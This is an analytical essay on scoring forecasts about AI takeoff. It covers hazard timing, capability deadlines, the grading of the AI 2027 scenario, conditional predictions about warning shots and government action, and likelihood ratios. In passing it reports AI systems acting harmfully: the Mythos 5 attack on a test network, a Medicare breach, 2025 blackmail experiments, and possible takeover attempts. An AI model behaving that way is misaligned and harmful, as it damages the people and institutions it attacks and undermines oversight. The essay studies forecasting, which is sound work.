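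Suppose both people expected the hazard to rise with the square of time, because AI would become much more dangerous as it improved. Then h(t) = kt², the added-up hazard is kt³/3, and w = (6/15)³ = 0.064. The probabilities become 0.1^0.064 = 0.86 and 0.7^0.064 = 0.98, a ratio of only about 1.1.

| When the risk was expected | Share of hazard before the end of 2026 | No event so far, from 90% | No event so far, from 30% | Ratio for the rival | What the 90% should be now |
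|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 4.7 | 37% |
| Constant | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 75% |
| Rising with the square of time | 0.064 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.1 | 88% |

The last column is the chance that the event happens by 2035, given that it has not happened yet. If both people expect the risk to come at the same times, the ratio is 7^w, which ranges from 1 to 7 depending on that timing.

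The claimant therefore has to state when the risk was expected to rise. If the original text doesn't include this, independent readers can infer a pattern from it, as they infer a probability. Someone who chooses the pattern today can explain away the years without the event by claiming that only the timing was off. With a rising hazard for the claimant and a constant one for the rival, the probabilities of no event by the end of 2026 are 0.86 and 0.87, so its absence barely distinguishes the two views. Using this defense should also reduce the credit the claimant would have received had the event happened by then, because the rising hazard gave it only a 14% chance, compared with 60% if the claimant's hazard were constant.

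Statisticians who study waiting times, such as how long patients survive, have worked out how to score these cases. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a version of the logarithmic score is proper for unfinished observations. Several popular alternatives are not. If the event has happened, the score depends on the probability density the forecast gave to that moment. If it has not, the score depends on S(t), the probability the forecast gave to the event not happening by time t. With a constant hazard, the claimant's score so far is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92, and the rival's is 0.14.

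*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers and Van Wallendael, 2026) gives a more general method. The scorer turns the forecast into a prediction of what an observer could see by the date of the check, then applies an ordinary proper score to that prediction. Assuming a constant hazard, the claimant's forecast implies a 60% chance of the event by the end of 2026, for a Brier score of 0.36, and the rival's implies 13%, for a score of 0.02. The method is fair only if the date of the check does not depend on whether the event has happened. A scorer who waits for a disaster in the news before checking predictions violates this condition.

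### Deadlines that follow capability

Many takeoff claims use a level of AI capability as their end point instead of a date. Examples are that warning shots will come "before AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) or that governments will act "before superintelligence". Christiano's test of whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one has the same structure. Such a claim fails only if the end point arrives before the predicted event, and we can't tell from the date how much of the time has passed.

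A scorer can instead measure time by AI capability. Suppose the chance of a warning shot before AI can do all AI research is 90% under the claim and 30% under its rival, and both spread the risk evenly over the doublings in the length of task AI can complete. If 14 of the 20 necessary doublings have happened without a warning shot, w is 0.7 and the ratio in the rival's favor is 3.9. If AI needs 40 doublings instead, w is 0.35 and the ratio is 2.0. Faster progress makes the lack of a warning shot stronger evidence against the claim because more of the claim's time has passed.

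Estimates of how much time remains can change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. If they are right, many "before AGI" claims will reach their deadline in little more than a year, so scorers should settle the definitions now.

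Even careful definitions leave room for argument. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher compares a company with only AI researchers to one with the best human researchers and no AI. Both definitions concern a choice that no company is likely to face exactly, so a judge might have to survey engineers and managers anonymously. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" precise enough to prove true or false, and expresses a wish that the company had also predicted some intermediate steps.

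When people dispute the end point, the scorer can choose an early, a middle and a late milestone and give a verdict for each. People from both sides should approve the milestones before anyone knows which will matter. No milestone may mention the predicted event. Otherwise, someone who predicted a warning shot before AGI could argue that AGI can't have arrived because there has been no warning shot.

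It is tempting to replace "before AGI" with the date when the forecaster expected AGI, but that changes the claim. Suppose someone gave 90% to a warning shot before AGI and 50% to AGI by the end of 2035. All that follows is that their probability of a warning shot by the end of 2035 was at least

0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4.

It could also have been close to 100%. The readers have to infer that number separately.

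### Grading the pace of progress

Some forecasts predict a sequence of events, so a scorer can check how fast those events are happening without waiting for the last one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario from 2025 to 2027, when AI takes over its own development. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, graded the scenario's 2025 predictions.

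For each measurable quantity, the group estimated a *pace of progress*, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. For example, if the scenario reaches some level after four months and the world takes six, the pace is 4/6, or about 0.67. The group averaged these paces within each category and then across categories. The overall pace was between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and the group summarized it as roughly 65%.

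| Quantity | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Two versions of the forecast | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

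At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario put in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from that autumn, called progress "roughly one month behind" because predictions for August had come true by the end of September. A delay of one month in the first six is a pace of about 83%, which is closer to 65% than "one month behind" sounds.

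The overall figure depends heavily on how the group combined different kinds of predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. When every prediction counts equally, the mean pace rises to 75% and the median to 84%. The group preferred to average by category because it was more sure how much computing power there would be than what a given amount would achieve. That is sensible, but nothing in the data determines how many points on a programming test are worth as much as $100 billion of company value. The type of average also matters. If one quantity moves at twice the predicted pace and another at half, the ordinary average is 1.25 times the predicted pace, while the geometric average is equal to it.

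A wrong starting point can also look like slow progress. The scenario's forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI software research in early 2025. By the end of that year, the speedup had only reached about the level they had originally estimated for the start. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The two results for coding tasks differ for a similar reason. The 0.66 comes from comparing reality with a graph that contained an error, and the 1.04 comes from comparing it with the path the forecasters' model implied.

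A pace below 1 doesn't necessarily count against the forecasters. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they thought the world would probably move more slowly than their story. Because they gave no probabilities for different paces, no scoring formula applies to the 65%.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% for its forecasts. The update changed the set of predictions, dropping old ones about test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. Dropping the disappointing programming score would raise the average, while dropping the predictions about computing power, which were mostly on schedule, would probably lower it. There was a case for removing old predictions, since they may be poor evidence of the current pace. But we can't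 tell how much of the rise came from faster progress unless someone grades both dates with the same set.

Three months later, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the scenario. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible, so the five-month figure could be well off. Still, extrapolating an average pace is risky when one of its components can start to speed up all the others.

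Grading the pace works best for quantities that rise steadily, such as investment or revenue, and it could suit the technical parts of Kokotajlo's 2021 story. It is little help with warning shots or laws. For example, AI 2027 expected China to bring its AI projects together in mid-2026, and in August the AI Futures Project thought this had not happened. A score such as "40% of the predicted pace" would not make sense for that prediction.

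### Five verdicts

The scorer needs separate labels for claims that have failed and claims whose time has not run out. For the second group, the scorer also chooses in advance how large a likelihood ratio must be to count as evidence, say 1.5 in either direction.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The event happened in time, under the written criteria | An AI wins gold at a Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 |
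| Failed | The deadline passed without the event, or something happened that the claim had ruled out | The chip shortage eases in 2024 because of many new factories |
| Open, with evidence for | Time remains, and events so far favor the claim over its rival | A power-seeking warning shot happens by 2050 |
| Open, with evidence against | Time remains, and events so far favor the rival | Forecasts from January 2026 of AI's programming ability that year |
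| Untestable so far | Nobody agrees on the event or end point, or the ratio is too close to 1 | World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one |

The power-seeking claim is still open because the Mythos 5 incident meets the definition only on a lenient reading. The incident is still evidence for the claim because such behavior was more likely in a world heading toward a clear case. The programming example comes from Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that published forecasts on January 14 and called them "much too conservative" with ten months still to go. Rapid change can therefore count against an open claim, as can uneventful years.

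The claim that governments have time to pass a new law that could stop a dangerous release is "untestable so far", because people disagree about when such a law would come too late. The invented 90% claim about 2035 is "open with evidence against" if the hazard is constant (a ratio of 2.2), and "untestable so far" if the hazard rises with the square of time (a ratio of 1.1). A scorer who can't tell from the original text which pattern the writer had in mind should publish both verdicts.

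The scorer dates each verdict and sets the date of the next check in advance, perhaps every December. "Met" and "failed" describe the event, not the forecaster's skill. The Olympiad claim, for example, was met although Christiano had given it only an 8% chance. The scorer also leaves a met claim out of any average score until its deadline has passed, unless the average includes open claims too, scored by the probability each forecast gave to the event not having happened yet.

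## Claims that hold only under a condition

Many claims about takeoff begin with "if", such as "if takeoff is slow, there will be warning shots" and "if a warning shot occurs, governments will act". Before looking at the outcome of such a *conditional prediction*, a scorer has to decide whether its condition was met.

### A bet that can become void

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti compared conditional statements to bets. For example, someone might bet that a team will win if its captain plays. If the captain plays, the bettor wins if the team wins and loses if it doesn't. If the captain doesn't play, the bet is void and everyone gets their money back. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, explains that de Finetti's 1936 theory gave "if A, then B" three possible values: true, false, and null whenever A is false.

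A scorer can treat predictions the same way. The forecaster states p, the probability of B supposing that A holds. If A holds, the Brier score is (p − o)² as usual, and if A doesn't hold, there is no score. Let r be the chance that A holds, and q the forecaster's real belief about B in that case. The expected score is

r × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)],

which is lowest at p = q for any r above zero. The rule therefore rewards honesty even from forecasters who doubt that A will ever happen.

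People sometimes read "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2019), in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, show what goes wrong. If John was not in Paris yesterday, this reading makes "if John was in Paris yesterday, then he will be in Milan tomorrow" true, whatever his travel plans. A forecaster could build a perfect record by predicting what would follow from a hundred things that never happen. The reading also inflates probabilities. Someone who gives a warning shot a 20% chance, and government action after it a 30% chance, must give "no warning shot, or action" a probability of

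1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86,

despite expecting governments to do nothing. When independent readers infer a probability from an old text, they should suppose that the condition holds and then ask how likely the text makes the outcome sound. In an experiment that Égré and colleagues describe, people judged conditional sentences as true, false or neither, and their answers fitted de Finetti's rule better than its rivals.

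"A causes B" is a stronger claim, because it compares what happens with A to what would have happened without it.

| Condition A | Outcome B | Conditional prediction | "Not A, or B" | "A causes B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Happens | Right, score (p − 1)² | True | Possible, but B might have happened anyway |
| Holds | Does not happen | Wrong, score p² | False | A was not enough this time |
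| Does not hold | Happens | Void | True | B did not need A |
| Does not hold | Does not happen | Void | True | Little evidence either way |

A void prediction may still have been well reasoned. "If Paul is in Paris, then Paul is in France" is sensible even when Paul is in Berlin. But a scorer who works from outcomes can't give credit for the reasoning.

### When the condition is a slow takeoff

The prediction "if takeoff is slow, there will be warning shots" is still pending because nobody knows yet whether takeoff is slow under Christiano's output test. Warning shots in Rohin Shah's broad sense have already happened, so with that meaning the prediction can no longer be wrong. It will be right if takeoff is slow and void if it isn't, and a scorer should wait to find out which before counting it as a success.

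A vague condition also lets a forecaster excuse a failed prediction. If a catastrophe came without warning, the forecaster could say that takeoff was not slow after all. If a forecaster makes ten conditional predictions at 90% each and six come true, the average Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50%. If the forecaster persuades the scorer that the condition didn't hold in three of the four failures, the average over the remaining seven predictions falls to 0.12. If the scorer voids all four failures, the average falls to 0.01.

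Someone can make this argument in good faith. In 2020 Shah thought that if warning shots did not happen, a discontinuity would probably be the reason. For someone trying to understand what went wrong, the absence of warning shots could well be evidence of a sudden jump. But a scorer can't use the outcome to decide whether the condition held. The safest arrangement is for one group of judges to rule on the speed of takeoff and another on the warning shots, with neither seeing the other's verdict.

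The problem is worse if slow takeoff is defined to include warning shots, as Kokotajlo preferred. The claim "if takeoff is slow, there will be warning shots" is then true by definition, so a forecaster can give it 100% and get a perfect score without predicting anything.

Even a looser definition distorts the result. Suppose a takeoff counts as slow when at least two of three signs appear: warning shots, public awareness of the risk, and several groups with powerful AI. Let each sign have a 50% chance, independently of the others. A takeoff then has a 50% chance of being slow, and a 37.5% chance of being slow with warning shots. The probability of warning shots in a slow takeoff is

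0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75,

although in this example a warning shot makes neither of the other signs more likely. The scorer should remove warning shots from the definition and judge the speed of takeoff by the remaining signs.

### Do the conditions behind Shah's percentages hold?

Shah's 2020 percentages apply only if AIs able to cause the damage in question do a significant amount of work, nobody has solved the problem in practice, and there has been no discontinuity.

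AI does a significant amount of work in December 2026, at least in software. METR guessed that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The Medicare breach and the Mythos 5 attack show that AI systems can do things comparable to crimes. It is less clear that they can cause the major damage Shah had in mind, such as secretly blowing up a building. Their success against a hardened test network does make large-scale digital damage plausible. None of the incidents shows an AI with a realistic way to attempt a takeover.

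The problem of making AI safe is plainly unsolved, but a scorer should have evidence of this other than the attack that fulfilled the prediction. Otherwise, the condition and the outcome would be the same event. Laboratory tests, such as the 2025 blackmail experiments and the replays of the Mythos 5 attack, provide separate evidence.

The condition about discontinuity is the most debatable. AI's hacking ability has been growing faster than before, and a judge could call some recent gains jumps. But Shah and Evan Hubinger were arguing about a jump from AIs that can barely deceive anyone to AIs that can coordinate a successful takeover. That has not happened, so the condition holds in the sense that mattered to them.

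| Level of damage | Shah's probability | Do the conditions hold? | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable to a crime | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Major | 60% | Disputed | No |
| Failed takeover | 20% | Not yet | No |

The 95% and 90% predictions are therefore not void, and they will receive Brier scores of 0.0025 and 0.01 once the scorer can count them under their deadline. The other two remain open, and a disaster would not count against the 20% prediction until AI had become capable of attempting a takeover.

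### Would governments act after a warning shot?

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares (So8res on LessWrong) doubted that an AI warning shot would lead to an effective government response. His test case was covid-19, which had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments still kept funding *gain-of-function research*, which gives viruses new abilities, some of them dangerous, in order to study them. Soares thought this should have been easy to stop, since it often depended on public money and had only a few enthusiastic researchers behind it. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that if governments can't manage the easier problem after a real pandemic, they won't manage the harder one after an AI warning shot.

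Kokotajlo replied that governments can be bad at one thing and good at something harder. He considered covid a single example and put the chance of a sane response to AI at perhaps 10%. Other commenters pointed to the slow spread of nuclear weapons and to the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". If anything, this supports Soares, since many people want AI.

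A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* added the reactions to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug as examples. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have.

Hubinger and Shah objected to the outcome Soares had chosen because they hoped mainly that a warning shot would change what AI companies do, so government inaction would not count against their view. Fabian Schimpf questioned whether the condition had been met, since officials who believed that the virus came from animals had no reason to treat it as a warning about laboratories. That would make Soares's test void. Bensinger had a good answer to this too, which was that governments also neglected investment in vaccines, which protect people from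 both natural and engineered viruses.

Events since 2022 have weakened Soares's example. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *Caring, the problem within*, credits an executive order by President Trump with finally leading to action on dangerous gain-of-function research, though Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* describes such research as broadly defunded since the pandemic, but still legal. A scorer who allowed governments two years to act would therefore reach a different verdict from one who allowed six. It also isn't clear that covid caused the change, because the United States had already paused funding for this research in 2014, after an earlier controversy, and later let the pause expire.

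The verdict on AI depends on what the scorer accepts as the condition and as the outcome. If Microsoft's Sydney chatbot was a warning shot and any binding law counts as action, California's SB 53 makes the prediction right. If an event must convert half the skeptics to count as a warning shot, nothing suggests that one has happened, so the prediction is pending. If the Medicare breach is the warning shot, many of the obvious responses came too early to count. The Illinois legislature had already passed its law, and the Commerce Department had issued its order six days before the breach. It is not yet clear whether governments will respond to the breach with a new binding rule.

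### Why one case cannot establish a cause

Even if Congress passed a strict law next month, that wouldn't show that the Medicare breach caused it. More capable AI makes incidents more likely and also worries politicians directly, so incidents and laws could happen around the same time without one causing the other.

A single case is also weak evidence for one view over another. Suppose one person thinks a warning shot raises the chance of a new law from 40% to 80%, while another thinks the chance is 60% either way. If a warning shot occurs and a law follows, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, in favor of the first view. Even ten independent warning shots, eight of them followed by laws, would give a ratio of only 2.5. The scorer also needs cases without a warning shot, where the first view predicts fewer laws than the second.

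Alarming events have led to binding treaties in some cases but not in others. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, countries agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which has phased out almost all the chemicals responsible.

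Preparation may explain these differences, since severity alone does not. When Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Before the discovery of the ozone hole, the UN had set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Three Mile Island released very little radiation, and the United States could fix the problems it exposed without other countries' help. The accident did lead the American nuclear industry to set up a system of mutual inspections, which became a model for an international one after Chernobyl.

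These comparisons suggest a more careful prediction that governments will sign a binding agreement if an AI incident harms several countries, has a clear cause, and comes when a trusted institution, a workable solution and political support are in place. Each added condition makes the prediction more plausible but more likely to become void. If each of the five has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five hold only about 3% of the time. Anyone who chooses the conditions after studying a few famous cases can make them fit those cases, so the conditions need to be tested on new cases.

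### A chain of probabilities

Under Soares's post, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would turn a future that was otherwise heading for doom into a flourishing one. Lifland called the numbers very rough:

| Step, supposing that the earlier ones have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot occurs | 75% |
| People working on AI safety have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% |
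| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% |
| The plan makes the difference between doom and a flourishing future | 5% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.66%. Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one happened, Larsen thought there was an 80% chance it would make people put more effort into alignment and slow down work on capabilities, and a 70% chance that this would succeed. The product is less than 5.6%, so Larsen could be more hopeful overall despite thinking warning shots much less likely.

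The logarithmic score works well for such chains because the scores for the separate steps add up. If a warning shot occurs but nobody has a good plan, Lifland's first two steps score

−ln 0.75 − ln 0.5 = 0.98,

and the last two are void. This equals −ln 0.375, the score for having given a 37.5% chance to that exact course of events. A forecaster can't gain by dividing the same story into more steps or fewer. Brier scores for the separate steps don't add up in this way.

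Lifland's first step can be scored once somebody defines a warning shot. The second needs a test of what counts as a good plan. The last can't be scored, because it compares the real future with one nobody will see.

A single probability for the whole chain of events would hide where forecasters disagree. One commenter's prediction market gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Traders who agreed with the 7% figure could think such an event was 75% likely but had only a 9% chance of persuading researchers, or that it was 10% likely and had a 70% chance of persuading them.

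### Questions chosen for what their answers would change

McCaslin and colleagues used conditional probabilities to find better forecasting questions. In 24 interviews, they asked for events that would raise or lower the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They arranged these events in *conditional trees*, diagrams in which each branch shows how much an event would change the estimate. The links did not have to be causal.

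The researchers rated the resulting 75 questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. An event that would change everything but almost certainly won't happen has a low value. One way to calculate it uses the logarithmic score. Someone who honestly states a probability x expects a score of

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

Let u be the current probability of catastrophe, c the chance that the answer to the question is yes, and u₁ and u₀ the probabilities of catastrophe after a yes and a no. The expected improvement from learning the answer is

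H(u) − c × H(u₁) − (1 − c) × H(u₀).

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a skeptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. Some event has a 20% chance of happening, and the skeptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if it did and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happened would improve the skeptic's expected score from about 0.056 to 0.051, which removes about 9% of the skeptic's uncertainty.

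In a study by McCaslin and colleagues, eight skilled forecasters compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those about 2050 to 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, would resolve 6.34% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

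The sample was only eight people, and they made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The comparison also favored the new questions, because the popular ones were not written to be informative about extinction. Still, it suggests that a scorer can settle a well-known claim precisely without learning much about the risk of extinction. In the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues, questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not among those whose answers would change many minds.

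### When a warning shot is bad news

In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if there was an administrative-disempowerment warning shot, in which AI systems restrict people's rights or assets, than if there wasn't. This surprised readers, one of whom had expected a warning to reduce the risk by frightening people into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of warning might be particularly hard to recover from.

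A warning shot can be evidence of danger and still help, so there need not be a contradiction. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 40% risk of extinction, or fairly safe, with a 5% risk. A warning shot has a 60% chance of occurring if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is fairly safe. After a warning shot, the probability that AI is dangerous rises to about 86%, which puts the risk of extinction at 35%. If the public reaction cuts that risk by a quarter, it is still 26%, compared with 16% when no warning shot occurs. The warning shot reduces the risk whether AI is dangerous or fairly safe, but extinction is still more likely after one. So "if there is a warning shot, extinction is more likely" does not mean that warning shots cause extinction.

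The adversarial collaboration asked about a deadlier kind of warning shot, one that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. Skeptics reportedly thought such events would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 from 0.10% to 0.25%, a small change in percentage points but a 2.5-fold increase. The concerned group would lower its estimate, mostly because it expected people to respond. These hypothetical changes are separate from those over eight weeks of discussion in 2023, when the median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%.

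Some had already reacted that way to real events. Three of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the project credited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4. Such a change is easier to check than a forecast about 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as their questions resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to.

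## Computing scores and comparing rival views

In 2020 Rohin Shah gave a 95% chance that AI would do minor damage, mostly to reputation or trust, and a 90% chance that it would do something comparable to a crime. His score means little on its own, so we compare it with the score of an invented rival who gave the same two events 50% and 30%. Shah set no deadline, so we assume that all four probabilities refer to the same deadline and that it has passed.

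### Three likelihood ratios from two claims

If the judges decide that both events happened, the average Brier scores are

Shah: [(0.95 − 1)² + (0.90 − 1)²] / 2 = 0.006

Rival: [(0.50 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)²] / 2 = 0.37

The rival's score is about 60 times as large, which makes Shah's win look overwhelming. The likelihood ratio is much more modest. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities together, and dividing Shah's result by the rival's, gives

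(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.30) = 5.7.

The ratio of 5.7 is still too high, because multiplying the probabilities treats the two events as independent and so counts the minor damage twice. An AI that embezzles money also reduces trust in its maker, so the crime causes the minor damage too. If it always does, the chance of both events is the chance of the crime, and the ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3.

To avoid double counting, the scorer can list outcomes that exclude one another and score only the one that occurred.

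| What happened | Shah | Invented rival | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 for the rival |
| Minor damage only | 5% | 20% | 4 to 1 for the rival |
| Both | 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 for Shah |

The result depends heavily on the verdict on the crime. Suppose the judges accept the minor damage but leave the crime unresolved, perhaps because they want more evidence about whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. Then only the 95% claim counts, and the ratio is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. If they rule that no AI did anything comparable to a crime before the deadline, the evidence favors the rival by 4 to 1. A scorer should publish the whole range and state which ruling produces each figure.

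Judges also make mistakes. In the study by Lehner and colleagues, each judge was correct about 88% of the time. A judge that reliable would report a crime with probability 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.80 on Shah's view, and 0.35 on the rival's. A report of a crime then favors Shah's view by only 2.3 to 1. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that such errors can also make the logarithmic score reward forecasters for stating less confidence than they have. With this judge, a forecaster who is 99% sure of an event gets the best expected score by saying 87%.

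### What a score has to beat

A scorer who invents a rival view can make it easy to beat, so it is fairer to compare a prediction with a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could have followed at the time. For Shah's claims, the baseline could be a cynic who expects every new technology to cause some trouble and gives 90% to both events. The cynic's Brier score is 0.01, almost as good as Shah's, and the likelihood ratio between them is 0.90/0.90 = 1. Compared with this baseline, Shah's success is no evidence of special insight into AI.

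Other useful baselines are "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The scorer should choose one before looking at the outcomes and apply it to the same questions the writer answered, because a Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the events are. Someone who always states the correct long-run frequency b of an event has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for an even chance but only 0.0475 for a 5% chance. A writer could therefore improve a poor average by adding twenty confident predictions about easy questions, such as whether AI will conquer a country next year.

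Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but answers 50% on every other question has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare-event question but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others averages about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better. People who worry about takeoff care most about rare disasters, so an average Brier score may reward the wrong skill. Reporting scores for rare events separately avoids this problem.

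### Why a few linked claims cannot rank forecasters

Even if the invented rival's probabilities were exactly right, both events would still happen 30% of the time, and in those cases Shah would look like a much better forecaster.

Scoring more claims makes it easier to tell which view is more accurate, but the improvement is slow. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, competes with others whose forecasts contain random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

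The winner of a large prediction contest may also not be one of its best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many worse ones happened to err in the direction that events took. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizable errors, which is surely more realistic for AI takeoff. Still, the most celebrated prediction of 2021 is in effect the winner of a large contest, so part of its success is probably luck.

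These simulations also assume that the questions are independent. If n claims all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent claims. Ten claims with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of such claims is ever worth more than two. Claims about takeoff may well be this closely linked, since faster AI progress makes revenue, incidents and new laws all more likely.

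When many questions depend on the same event, one lucky guess can put a forecaster at the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions asked in 2024 about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who answers them all as if one party were certain to win the election has a good chance of ranking first, while one who honestly allows for both results does not. Similarly, someone who assumed very fast AI progress in 2021 could be right about ten things in 2026 because of that one guess. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that a single surprise doesn't decide the ranking. For takeoff, that could mean scoring a writer's claims from 2018 against events up to 2021, for example, and new claims from 2022 against later events, though few writers made enough checkable claims for this.

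### The 2022 tournament

The best set of precise forecasts from before 2023 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were either experts in one of these subjects or superforecasters, generalists with proven forecasting records. They had incentives to be accurate and gave their own numbers, so nobody has to infer what they meant.

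By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
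| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The forecasts in the Olympiad bet look better when compared with these figures. Paul Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure and more than three times the superforecasters', and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16% was more accurate than either group's forecast.

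If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favor the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how quickly AI models improved. If one surprise explains them all, the fair ratio is closer to the ratio for a single question, which ranges from 2.2 to 3.7.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year, the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

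Across all the tournament's settled questions, however, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

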